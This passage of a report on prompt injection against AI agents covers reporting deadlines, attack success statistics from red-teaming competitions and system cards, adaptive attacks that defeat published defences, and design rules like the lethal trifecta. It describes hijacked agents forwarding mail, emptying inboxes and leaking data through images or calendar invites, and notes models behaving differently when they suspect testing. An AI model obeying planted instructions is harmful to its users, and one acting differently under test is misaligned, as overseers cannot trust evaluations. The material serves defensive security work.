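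The EU AI Act comes somewhat closer. Its definition of a serious incident includes death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. A large leak of personal data might count as such a breach. If so, the voluntary code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, would give the developer up to 15 days to report it. The code allows 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for serious cybersecurity breaches involving the model, such as theft of its weights, and 10 days for a death. But the duty to report falls on the model's developer, who may never learn that a customer's email assistant leaked data.

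The Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. These systems must resist attempts to manipulate them by exploiting their vulnerabilities. This requirement clearly covers prompt injection, but it sets no deadline for fixing vulnerabilities. A general email or coding assistant is not normally a high-risk system.

None of these laws therefore requires a developer to fix an ordinary prompt injection flaw within a set number of days. The closest thing to a time limit written specifically for agents is the British NCSC's interim advice that operators should be able to stop an agent immediately, but the advice does not include a duty to stop it when someone reports a flaw.

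### One exploited flaw under each regime

Suppose an email assistant runs entirely on its maker's servers. Criminals send messages that make it forward confidential mail, and the maker finds evidence in its logs. Several US agencies and European companies use the assistant, which has a Class C certification from FedRAMP. The flaw has no CVE identifier because the maker can fix the service without customers having to do anything.

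| Regime | Deadline to report | Deadline to fix or reduce the risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BOD 26-04 | None for the maker | No KEV deadline without a CVE |
| FedRAMP, if rated N4 | Monthly report; should also handle it as a reportable incident | Up to 5 days to evaluate, then 4 days to lower the rating |
| Cyber Resilience Act, if the assistant has an installed app | 24 hours, 72 hours, then 14 days after a measure is available | "Without delay", from December 2027 |
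| Cyber Resilience Act, if it is only a website | Probably none | Probably none |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | None | None |
| EU AI Act | Possibly 15 days if the leak is a serious incident | No number of days |

The most important fact in this case is that attackers are already using the flaw, but the US directive does not account for it because a flaw without a CVE gets a "no" on the question of KEV status. An agency could still answer the other three questions itself and arrive at a deadline of 14 or 60 days, but it has no access to the maker's servers, so it could only disconnect the assistant or restrict its permissions.

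FedRAMP's rules work better here, but the deadline depends heavily on the impact rating. If the maker decides that the leak is disruptive for more than one agency, the rating is N4 and the maker has four days after its evaluation. If it calls the effect "narrow", the rating is N2 and it has 48 days. The maker chooses the rating itself, and the shorter deadline is more expensive to meet. FedRAMP warns that reckless or deliberate misjudgements will affect a provider's certification, but it may discover them only after an incident.

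In Europe, the website-only version might still require reports under other laws. If the forwarded mail contained personal data, the organisation responsible for the data normally has 72 hours to notify the regulator under the EU's general data protection law. This duty arises from the leak, so it would not apply if the attack made the assistant delete a calendar entry or send an insult, unless that affected personal data in some other way.

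If the maker did request a CVE, CISA could add the flaw to the KEV catalog. FedRAMP would then expect the maker to remediate the flaw by CISA's due date, even if the maker had already fully mitigated it. Whether the maker could meet that date would depend on whether the CVE described a flaw in the product, such as forwarding mail to outside addresses on a sender's instructions, or the model's instruction confusion. The maker has a reason not to request a CVE, since the strictest US deadline applies only to flaws that have one.

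## Experiments on how often attacks succeed and how well defences hold

Severity ratings and deadlines both depend on how often an attack works and whether it still works after a fix, which developers can partly test. Engineers can often test a patch for an ordinary bug by running the exploit once before the patch and once after it, but a single run is much weaker evidence for a language model because its responses vary. Developers therefore measure the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. This rate depends heavily on who designed the attacks and how many attempts they had.

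### From one attempt to many

Suppose an attack succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, so the result of one has no bearing on the next. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

With a 1% success rate and 100 attempts, this is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

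| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 10% | 65% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

If an attacker sends one email each to 1,000 people, the expected number of victims is more useful than the chance of at least one. The expected number is n × p, the number of emails times the success rate, so a 1% rate gives ten victims on average, even if the attempts are not independent.

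The formula assumes that attempts are independent, which is rarely true in practice. A model that has learned to ignore a certain wording will probably ignore it the next time too, so repeating the attack adds less to the chance of success than the formula predicts. An operator who notices the first attempts and blocks the sender also lowers the attacker's chances. But an attacker who learns from each failure can improve the next attempt, in which case a calculation based on the first attempt's success rate gives too low a result.

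### The US government's hijacking tests

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from January 2025, measured the effects of better attacks and of repeated ones. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, ran the tests in AgentDojo, a framework from ETH Zurich that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, the messaging program Slack and a bank. In each test, a user gives the agent a legitimate task, and the material the agent reads contains instructions for a malicious one. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the malicious task.

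The agent ran on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to such attacks. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then organised a red-teaming exercise, an authorised attempt to find a system's weaknesses by attacking it. They developed new attacks on some of the workspace tasks and measured them on others, so the result did not depend on tuning an attack to one task. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, and the new attacks also worked in the other three environments.

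The model is long out of date, so neither figure applies to current agents. But both measurements used the same model, and a developer who relied on the 11% figure would have badly underestimated the flaw.

CAISI also looked separately at five malicious tasks, which ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting the user's five largest files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt per attack to 80% with 25.

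If the attempts had been independent, each with a 57% chance of success, two would have been enough to reach 82%, and at least one of 25 would almost always have succeeded. Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the gap. If an attack always worked for four tasks and never for the fifth, the average would be 80% however often the attacker tried. Applying the formula to an average overstates the chance of success whenever the rates differ, so a developer should apply it to each harmful action separately.

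### Public competitions

Gray Swan AI, a company that tests the security of AI systems, ran a competition to attack AI agents in March and April 2025. Its sponsors included the UK AI Security Institute and several developers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts against agents built on 22 models. They competed for $171,800 in prizes across 44 scenarios with simulated tools. Participants made the agents break their rules more than 62,000 times, and attacks succeeded against every model on every behaviour it was tested on.

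Indirect prompt injections succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed into the chat. For forbidden actions, the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%. Participants chose their own methods and targets, which may explain some of the difference. Still, the results suggest that a developer who tests an agent only through its chat window will miss much of the risk.

The researchers then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and ran them against 19 models. A single attempt succeeded on 20% to 60% of the behaviours, depending on the model, and ten attempts succeeded on nearly all of them for most models. This is much closer to the formula than CAISI's result, since ten independent attempts with a 20% chance each would produce at least one success 89% of the time. The difference is probably because these attempts drew on a pool of different attacks, while CAISI repeated the same ones.

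*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Gray Swan competition that covered only indirect attacks. Its 464 participants attacked 13 models in scenarios that involved calling tools, writing code or operating a computer screen. An attack normally succeeded only if the agent took a harmful action and its reply to the user showed no sign of it.

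Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. An attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its reply hid the attack. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but its reply hid the attack in only about half of those. For Claude Opus 4.5, the published figures imply a harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts. These higher figures are often the relevant ones for severity, because a user whose agent transfers money to a criminal has lost the money even if the agent mentions the transfer.

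The success rate also depends on the denominator. The participants made 271,588 attempts, chose 67,634 of them to submit for judging after seeing the agent's response, and succeeded 8,648 times, which is 3.2% of attempts or 12.8% of submissions. In the 2025 competition, 62,000 of 1.8 million attempts succeeded, or about 3.4%, but Zou and colleagues give an overall rate of 12.7% because they count user sessions. The lower rates in the later competition are therefore not evidence that agents became safer.

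Dziemian and colleagues consider their success rates an upper limit for single-turn attacks. Participants could see the whole conversation and knew which action they had to cause, whereas a criminal would usually have to guess. The organisers also had developers switch off separate filters where possible. But attacks over several turns might succeed more often, and criminals who expect to steal a lot may put in more effort than participants competing for $40,000 in prizes.

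Participants could adapt a strategy that worked on one model to attack others. For several models, the number of successful attacks began to climb faster after 4,000 to 9,000 attempts, possibly because participants had found an effective strategy and were reusing it. One participant's template worked, with only small changes, in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Because attackers can learn in this way, the independence formula understates the defender's risk.

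Attacks that worked on more robust models also tended to work on less robust ones. Those that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models, but none of the attacks taken from Qwen3 VL, one of the less robust models, worked on Opus 4.5. A developer with a less robust model should therefore take a report about a competitor's more robust one seriously. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* adds that the sharp differences in robustness can help customers choose a model, although more capable models were not consistently more robust.

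### Defences against attackers who adapt

These competitions mostly tested models without additional protection. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and some against jailbreaks. Researchers had usually evaluated these defences with a fixed list of old attacks, or with automated attacks not adapted to the defence, and the reported attack success rate was near zero for most of them.

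Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks, which an attacker changes in response to the defence. In the automated versions, a program repeatedly proposes attack texts, scores the defended model's responses and uses the most promising texts to produce the next set. The researchers also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants.

Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time. They included four different approaches:

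- **Instructions in the prompt.** Marking which text to trust, or repeating the user's request after the outside material, had reduced success to as little as 1% for the fixed attacks. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time.
- **Training on known attacks.** A model trained to resist injections had a success rate of 2% on the fixed test and 96% on the adaptive one.
- **Filters.** Three of four detectors failed more than 90% of the time, and the fourth failed 71% of the time.
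- **Hidden checks.** One defence runs the agent a second time with a different request and compares its actions. It failed 76% of the time against an attacker who did not know how it worked, and 95% against one who did.

On a selected set of scenarios, the human participants collectively succeeded in every case, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. A developer who tests only with an automated attacker may therefore miss attacks that a group of motivated people would find.

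The study deliberately gave attackers a lot of computing power, and the automated attacks on filters could use the filter's confidence score, which a criminal may not be able to see. It shows that the defences can fail, but not how hard they would be to defeat in a real product. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers. A filter that takes criminals several days to defeat could give a developer time to prepare something better, but the near-zero success rate of old attacks against it is not a good reason to lower the severity of a flaw.

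### Results in system cards

Developers publish their own test results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. These results cover more recent models than the competitions do, but each developer chooses its own attacks, agents and way of counting.

In Anthropic's February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6, the success rate of attacks depended heavily on the setting. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts to attack the model in a restricted coding environment failed. When the model operated a graphical interface without additional safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. Eight independent attempts at 17.8% would have been enough to reach 78.6%, so repeating attacks helped much less than the formula for independent attempts predicts.

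Digital Applied (2026) reports a 0.41% success rate for adaptive attacks on coding tasks against Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, compared with 2.09% against Claude Opus 4.8. The test allowed 200 attempts per scenario, so the meaning of the 0.41% depends heavily on whether it counts attempts or scenarios. If 0.41% of independent attempts succeed, an attacker with 200 attempts has a 56% chance of at least one success. If attackers succeeded in only 0.41% of scenarios after 200 attempts each, the protection is far stronger. Anthropic also states that Mythos 5, the same model with fewer restrictions, achieved the best result up to that time on Gray Swan's external injection benchmark.

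OpenAI's August 2026 tests of GPT-5.6 Sol measured direct and indirect attacks separately. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, direct attacks by GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, succeeded about 0.05% of the time. Indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time, about 75 times as often, so the direct rate alone is a poor guide to the risk for an agent that reads strangers' email.

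| Model | What the test measured | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Attacks on an agent using a graphical interface, with safeguards, by the 200th attempt | 57.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Adaptive attacks on coding tasks, with 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Indirect attacks, averaged over OpenAI's test environments | 3.77% |

The attacks, the tasks and possibly the units differ between these figures, so they do not show that Fable 5 resists injection better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Even one developer's results can be hard to compare over time. Anthropic reported better injection resistance for Claude Sonnet 5 than for Sonnet 4.6, but based this partly on a new benchmark, whose scores cannot be compared directly with those in older cards.

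The newest models also suspect more often that they are being tested. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model, and that Anthropic therefore considers their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* notes that OpenAI saw more signs of such awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. These observations are not specific to injection tests, but if a model is more careful when it suspects a test, attacks will succeed less often in tests than in real use.

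### Why a low average does not settle severity

An average over many attacks combines trivial and disastrous outcomes. Among CAISI's five tasks, the theft and deletion of files had a low success rate but would do far more damage than the harmless email. Downloading and running a malicious program had a high success rate and could let the attacker take over the computer. The 57% average describes none of these three risks well. A rule based on it would overstate the risk of the harmless email and understate the risk of the malicious program.

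A low average attack success rate can also hide weak points. Claude Opus 4.5's overall rate was 0.5%, but participants found at least one working attack for 13 of its 37 behaviours. A developer whose product relies on one of those 13 can learn very little from the average over all 37.

Severity also depends on how many attempts an attacker can make. At a success rate of 0.5%, far below OpenAI's 50% threshold for bounty payments, 10,000 emails would hijack about 50 agents, though probably fewer in practice because criminals lack the information that the competition gave attackers. To judge severity, a developer needs to estimate how often each harmful action succeeds, how many attempts are likely and how much damage one success does. Some actions are so damaging that a developer should treat the flaw as urgent after a single success.

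### Testing whether a fix worked

If OpenAI had retrained its browser agent after the resignation email attack and the agent had then ignored the same email, it might have learned to resist planted instructions in general or only to recognise that email. The attack might also have failed by chance. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed, although nobody had tried to fix anything.

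A developer can repeat a test to largely rule out chance as the reason an attack failed. An attack that works 10% of the time must be tried 29 times before the chance that every attempt fails drops below 5%. In general, if an attack has failed n times in a row, its true success rate is probably below about 3/n. After 100 failures, the rate could still be close to 3%, and at that rate an attacker who made another 100 attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

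Repeating the reported email tests the defence against only that email, however many times the developer does it. The defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* had passed tests with many different attacks before adaptive attackers defeated them. Seeing one reported attack fail on a rerun is weaker evidence than those tests were, so a rule that lets a developer close a case on that basis requires very little evidence.

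Engineers use regression tests to check that a change has not brought back an old problem. For an agent, the developer can store every reported attack and run each one many times against every new version. This is useful because newer models can be worse in some respects. OpenAI, for example, found that GPT-6.2 Astra had become worse at resisting some jailbreaks and had to adjust it. Google already does part of this work by cataloguing new injection attacks from its own testers and outside programmes, and Google DeepMind (2025) describes an automated system that constantly attacks Gemini.

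Stored attacks become less useful over time, though. Dziemian and colleagues ran their 2,679 successful attacks against Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been in the competition. The attacks succeeded 16% of the time, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro may well be more robust, but participants had designed attacks for the older model and none for the newer one, so the rates would differ somewhat even if the two were equally robust.

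A better regression test includes adaptive attempts. The developer gives testers the repaired agent, explains the fix and asks them to cause the same harmful action with any wording they like. The testers should get the same time and number of attempts against the old version, so that the developer can tell how much the fix helped. The developer should also measure the new attacks on tasks that the testers did not use to develop them, as CAISI did. If testers needed 50 attempts before the change and 5,000 after it, the fix is a real mitigation but not a remediation.

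Even this test can only show that a fix has failed. Nasr and colleagues stress that testing cannot prove a defence robust, because a stronger attacker may still break it. If the testers find no successful attack, the developer should record how hard they tried, so that others can judge the result.

Adaptive testing also takes time, which is a problem under a three-day deadline. The competitions ran for weeks, and retraining a model adds to the delay. A developer can instead start by removing the tool that the attack used. This fix is quicker to check because an agent cannot call a tool it doesn't have. Testers still have to look for other ways to cause the same harm. In Owiredu-Ashley's experiment, the agent that could no longer send email leaked the information through a calendar invitation.

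## How the deployment changes the severity of the same flaw

The severity of a prompt injection flaw depends on the deployment as well as the model, and can change as soon as an administrator connects the agent to another tool or data source.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, defines three terms for comparing installations. The "reachable surface" is all the data, systems, actions and outside destinations available to an agent. The "effective blast radius" is the harm still possible once security controls apply. The "maximum completed effect" is the most consequential thing the agent can do before it needs another independent decision. OpenAI advises companies to base an incident's severity on the blast radius and the completed effect, so two customers can correctly rate the same injection differently.

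### What changes the harm

Nagaraja and Bahsi, who modelled attacks on a healthcare assistant, separate an attack's preconditions from its execution and its impact. The deployment mostly affects the preconditions and the impact, because it determines who can give the model text and what happens if the model follows instructions in it.

An indirect injection reaches an agent through untrusted content that the agent reads. An assistant that reads only its company's handbook is much harder to attack than one that reads email from anyone, although internal sources can also carry outside text, such as a stranger's message forwarded by a colleague. The exposure question in the US directive covers part of this factor, but it was written for network access.

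Access to private data matters most when the agent can also send information out. OpenAI describes an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. Requiring approval for replies limits what the agent can send that way, but it has already read the sensitive records by then and might disclose them by another permitted route.

The harm also depends on which actions the agent can take and whether anyone can reverse them. eWeek's *Claude-for-Chrome Pilot* reports that in a 2025 test of Anthropic's browser agent, Claude read a fake email with instructions to delete all messages "for security reasons" and emptied the user's inbox without asking. If the agent could only have archived messages, the same attack would have been a nuisance.

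Agents often inherit the rights of whoever starts them. If an agent signs in as the finance director, a successful injection gives an attacker the finance director's access, even if the task was to book a meeting room. OpenAI recommends giving each agent its own identity and short-lived credentials that cover only the current task.

Memory that lasts between sessions lets one successful injection affect later tasks and, if several people share the agent, other users. Credentials can also outlast a task. Stopping an agent may not cancel an access token that another service already holds, so responders have to cancel the token as well.

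The number of users matters too, because a success rate that hardly concerns any one of them can still add up to many victims.

Finally, some deployments require a person to approve each action. Microsoft's classification lowers the severity of an injection if the victim has to click, but there is little evidence that routine approval justifies that large a reduction.

### The lethal trifecta

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Simon Willison (2025), the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", warns against combining three capabilities that together can enable data theft: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally.

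The attacker's instruction arrives in the untrusted content, the private data gives the attacker something to steal, and the external channel carries it away. Removing any one of these capabilities prevents the theft, even if the attacker has fooled the model completely. Unlike filtering, this works without having to recognise the attack. Willison considers a filter that catches 95% of attacks a failure by the standards of web security, because attackers will keep looking for the other 5%.

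Removing the external channel usually reduces an agent's usefulness the least, since many agents are useful because they read private data and outside content. Willison has collected dozens of such attacks on commercial products and writes that vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by closing the channel.

Finding every channel is difficult, though. An agent can leak data by loading an image or by offering the user a link, because the web address can contain the stolen information. Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* (2026) describes how Microsoft's Copilot Cowork had the seemingly harmless ability to email its own user without approval. Those emails could include images from outside websites, so a user who opened one could unknowingly send data to an attacker.

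Users can also create the trifecta themselves by combining tools from different makers, none of whom controls the whole combination. Claude Desktop Extensions, which LayerX and Anthropic disagreed about, allowed such combinations.

It seems reasonable to treat the trifecta as a measure of how bad a successful attack would be, and to estimate separately how likely one is. Newer models seem better at resisting prompt injection. Willison's *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”* (2026) reports on a public challenge in which participants sent about 6,000 emails to an assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6 and failed to extract a secret. But if the attempts had been independent, this result would still be compatible with a success rate of about 1 in 2,000, and Willison notes that a more sophisticated attacker might succeed.

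The trifecta covers only data theft, but an attack can do harm without stealing data. The agent that deleted an inbox did not need to send anything to the attacker, and the agent in OpenAI's demonstration sent a resignation letter without revealing any private data.

### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) broadens the trifecta to include such actions. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta wants an agent to have at most two of three properties within a session:

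- it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change state or communicate externally.

"Changing state" means altering something, such as deleting a file or making a payment. An agent that needs all three properties in a single session should not work autonomously and needs at least supervision, through human approval or another reliable check. The idea follows a rule for programmers of Google's Chromium browser that code should combine no more than two of untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege (*Chromium Docs*, quoted in Willison, 2025).

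Meta illustrates the rule with an email assistant that receives a spam message with instructions to forward the user's inbox. The developer can let the assistant read messages only from trusted senders, so the instructions never reach it. The developer can instead run it in a test environment without real data, so there is nothing to steal. A third option is to let the assistant read everything but send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. An agent's configuration may also change during a session. For example, an agent could research something on the web and then permanently lose its outside connections before opening internal files.

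Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, welcomed the rule but objected that Meta's diagram labelled every pair of properties "safe". An agent that reads untrusted text and can change state may do harm even without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that an agent without access to sensitive systems, such as one in a tight sandbox, cannot change anything critical to its user's security. Meta changed the label to "lower risk". Ayzenberg's reply largely answers the objection for the user, but a hijacked agent with an empty account and open internet access could still send spam to other people.

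Memory creates another gap, because Meta counts properties per session. An agent could read a malicious page in one session and save an instruction from it, then load the instruction in a later session that has private data and email but no outside content. Neither session would appear to break the rule unless the developer counted the memory as untrustworthy input.

Meta also says that the rule does not address less serious results of injection, such as misinformation in an answer. These can still be expensive, as when an assistant tells its user that a fraudulent invoice is genuine. The rule helps developers decide whether a design is acceptable, but it is little help in deciding how quickly to respond to a flaw, because it doesn't account for how many users an attack affects or how much damage it does.

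### How carefully people approve actions

Human approval is Meta's main exception, so it matters how carefully people review requests. The best figures come from a study in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), in which 1,053 paid professional testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission request displayed a clearly dangerous command.

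The testers refused the command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. Their refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode, which uses a classifier (a model that sorts actions into safe and risky) to review each action, blocked 89% of the same commands.

If approval catches 13.6% of harmful requests, an injection that would succeed 1% of the time succeeds 0.86% of the time. An attacker who sent 10,000 emails would have about 86 victims instead of 100. That reduction is a poor reason to lower an attack's severity rating from Critical to Important.

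People may be more careful with their own files than the testers were in a test environment. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was making auto mode the default. But its usage data show that developers accept 97% of permission requests, which suggests that they approve most of them by habit, though most of the requests are probably harmless. Developers do object to some decisions. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, though often because they want different code rather than because the plan is dangerous.

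Human approval also caught little that the classifier missed. Auto mode missed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six of those. A company that already has automated review should not assume that a person will catch what that review misses.

Rarer and clearer requests might work better. OpenAI recommends showing reviewers the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination, not just the name of a familiar service. A request to send the payroll file to an unknown address is easier to judge than the fiftieth request to run a command. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Its study did not test such requests, so the 13.6% figure may be too low for them.

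Automated review also has limits. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 injection scenarios, ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three Claude models in auto mode. But without auto mode, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models, so the models themselves provided most of the protection. The benefit of review was clearer for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where a similar mode reduced the success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%. The testers had optimised the attacks against an older Claude model and did not adapt them to the systems tested, so the test was weaker than one with adaptive attackers.

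In August 2026, the researcher Johann Rehberger bypassed auto mode with an attack that did not rely on the model following planted instructions. Rehberger reports that the attack succeeded in 80% of attempts. Rehberger and Willison agree that unattended agents need an isolated environment with restricted network access. OpenAI also advises against relying only on a reviewing model to prevent effects that must never happen automatically.

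### One injection in four deployments

Suppose a researcher reports that planted text makes a model follow an attacker's instructions about 2% of the time. There is no sign that criminals are using the attack, but they could easily automate it. The model runs in four products.

The table applies published criteria to this invented case. No company or agency has issued these ratings. The severities follow Microsoft's classification and OpenAI's advice to consider the completed effect, and they give little credit for routine approval. The response times are adapted from CISA's table and are counted from when the responsible team confirms the report.

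| Deployment | Likely severity | First mitigation | Response time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot without tools | No security rating | Stop the interface from loading outside images | Next regular model update |
| Email assistant | Critical | Let it write drafts but not send or delete | 3 days to restrict it; 14 days for a tested longer-term protection |
| Coding agent with a shell | Critical | Run it in isolation, without stored credentials | 3 days |
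| Unattended agent in a release pipeline | Critical, ahead of the others | Suspend it and revoke its publishing credentials | 24 hours |

The chatbot reads documents that its user uploads, and an instruction planted in one of them can make its answer wrong. Microsoft would treat this as a content-related issue. That rating holds only if the chatbot has no hidden way to send data out. If its interface loads images from web addresses that the model writes, an attacker could extract the conversation, and the flaw would need as urgent a response as one in the email assistant.

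The email assistant has all three of Meta's properties, and an attacker needs only to send a message. CISA's table allows 14 days for an automatable attack with partial impact on an exposed system. That is reasonable for developing and testing a better protection, but too long to leave the assistant unrestricted, because switching off a tool is much quicker. Blocking messages to outside addresses would be less disruptive than allowing only drafts, but it would not have stopped the resignation letter, which went to the user's own chief executive.

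The coding agent runs on a developer's laptop and asks before running each command. Under a literal reading of Microsoft's rules, the flaw might be only Important because the developer has to click to approve. Critical seems more accurate because the testers rarely refused a dangerous command. A shell can give an attacker control of everything the developer's account can reach, so CISA's table allows 3 days if the laptop counts as exposed and 60 if it does not. Sixty days is too long because the agent reads packages and bug reports written by strangers.

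Stronger limits on what an agent can do could justify a lower severity. In an example from OpenAI, text in a code repository tells an agent to install an unapproved dependency and disable a security test. The repository's rules block the change, and the agent can propose a fix but not merge it. The agent may waste time or propose something harmful, but the damage does not reach production.

The release agent reads public bug reports and can publish new versions of a program without anyone checking them. One successful attack could put malicious code on the computer of everyone who installs the update, and withdrawing the release would not repair those computers. This risk is realistic, since attackers compromised releases of the coding tool Cline through an agent that sorted bug reports (Willison, 2026, in *security*). CISA's table allows three days, but the maintainers can suspend the agent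 within minutes and publish releases by hand. They should also check recent releases before restarting the agent, although CISA requires such a check only for exploited flaws.

The model's developer sees the same flaw in all four cases but cannot set one deadline that suits every product. It should therefore warn the product makers quickly, even if retraining the model takes weeks.

### How developers have restricted their products

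Developers have responded to these differences by limiting who can use an agent, which sites it can visit and what it can do without permission. They have since relaxed many of the limits.

Anthropic released its Chrome extension as a pilot in August 2025. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), Anthropic blocked the agent from financial, adult and pirated-content sites, and required users to confirm actions such as publishing, purchasing and sharing personal data. Engadget's *Claude's Chrome plugin is now available to all paid users* reports that Anthropic later gave access to all paying users, not just subscribers on its $200-a-month plan.

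Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* announced the end of the pilot stage in 2026. A classifier now approves actions by default, though users can switch back to manual approval. Anthropic still blocks adult and pirated-content sites, but Claude can visit financial sites with the user's permission.

Anthropic justifies the change with lower attack success rates. Without additional safeguards, attacks that reached the model in its current test succeeded 17.6% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 3.8% against Opus 5. With the safeguards, none succeeded against Opus 5, and 0.3% did against Fable 5, all in scenarios that Anthropic considers low-severity. Attacks are therefore less likely to succeed, but a successful one could do more harm because the agent can now reach a bank account. A new attack that defeated the safeguards would deserve a faster response than it would have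 during the pilot.

OpenAI similarly restricted the agent mode in its Atlas browser, which it offered as a preview for Plus, Pro and Business users (*Introducing ChatGPT Atlas*). According to *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT agent on Atlas*, the agent could not run code, download files, install extensions or use other programs on the computer. Users could keep it logged out of their accounts, and it was supposed to pause on sensitive sites unless the user was watching. When Willison tried GitHub and a banking site soon after the launch, the pause did not seem to work.

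Atlas stopped working on 9 August 2026. International Business Times' *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT for Chrome So It Can Read Your Tabs* reports that OpenAI has since brought its browser-control features to a Chrome extension for all ChatGPT plans. With the right permissions, the extension's agent can act on signed-in sites such as Gmail, send messages and download files, which the Atlas agent could not do.

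Lockdown Mode is stricter but optional. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (February 2026) presented it as a setting for higher-risk users, along with warning labels for riskier features. By June, OpenAI was rolling it out to personal accounts, including free ones.

OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* describes a setting that limits web browsing to stored copies of pages and disables agent mode, deep research and file downloads for data analysis. The setting is meant to stop stolen data from leaving, which removes one part of the trifecta, but injected text can still reach the model and make its answers wrong. It leaves memory unchanged and does not affect network access in the coding agent Codex. Administrators of managed workspaces choose which apps remain available, and OpenAI advises them not to enable untrusted apps, or actions in trusted apps whose effects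 an attacker might be able to see.

The security company Check Point found a way around ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode through its previews of web pages, and OpenAI fixed the problem on its servers, according to TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment*. The setting is still a good mitigation for someone who uses ChatGPT to discuss sensitive documents, but it doesn't help someone who needs a browser agent, because it switches the agent off.

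### Who should set the limits

Developers can change a limit they control centrally for everyone at once, including people who never hear about the flaw. They can also see attack patterns across many customers. Users are in a poor position to make these security decisions. Willison calls it unfair to expect them to judge when a logged-in browser agent is safe, and he similarly criticizes Notion for letting end users decide whether to connect its agent to services such as Gmail and GitHub.

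The argument for letting deployers choose an agent's limits is that they know what data it handles and how much harm an interruption would do. A hospital and a games company may reasonably want different limits on the same product. Willison reports that OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, said Lockdown Mode is not meant for everyone because it reduces functionality. Excessive limits can also backfire. OpenAI warns that they may push people towards less controlled tools, and Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests.

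It seems best for developers to set safe defaults and block the most dangerous combinations, and for deployers to be free to add restrictions. Anthropic already does some of this. Its auto mode never approves sending secrets to outside destinations, so a user who wants to do that must leave the mode or run the command personally. Organisations can use Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome admin controls* to restrict which sites the agent visits, and Anthropic applies their blocklists even to sites that individual users have permitted.

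Only an administrator who knows what the agent can reach should be able to loosen a default limit, not a user in the middle of a task. The developer also needs a way to restore the limit during an emergency. Otherwise, the developer could announce a mitigation within three days while customers with the most permissive settings remained exposed.

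## Case records of reports, fixes and refusals to fix

When a researcher reports a flaw in a vendor's agent, the vendor's response usually stays private until the researcher publishes an account. These accounts often give dates and sometimes include the vendor's reply, so outsiders can see whether the vendor accepted the report, what it changed and whether the change lasted.

### Leaks that vendors fixed on their own servers

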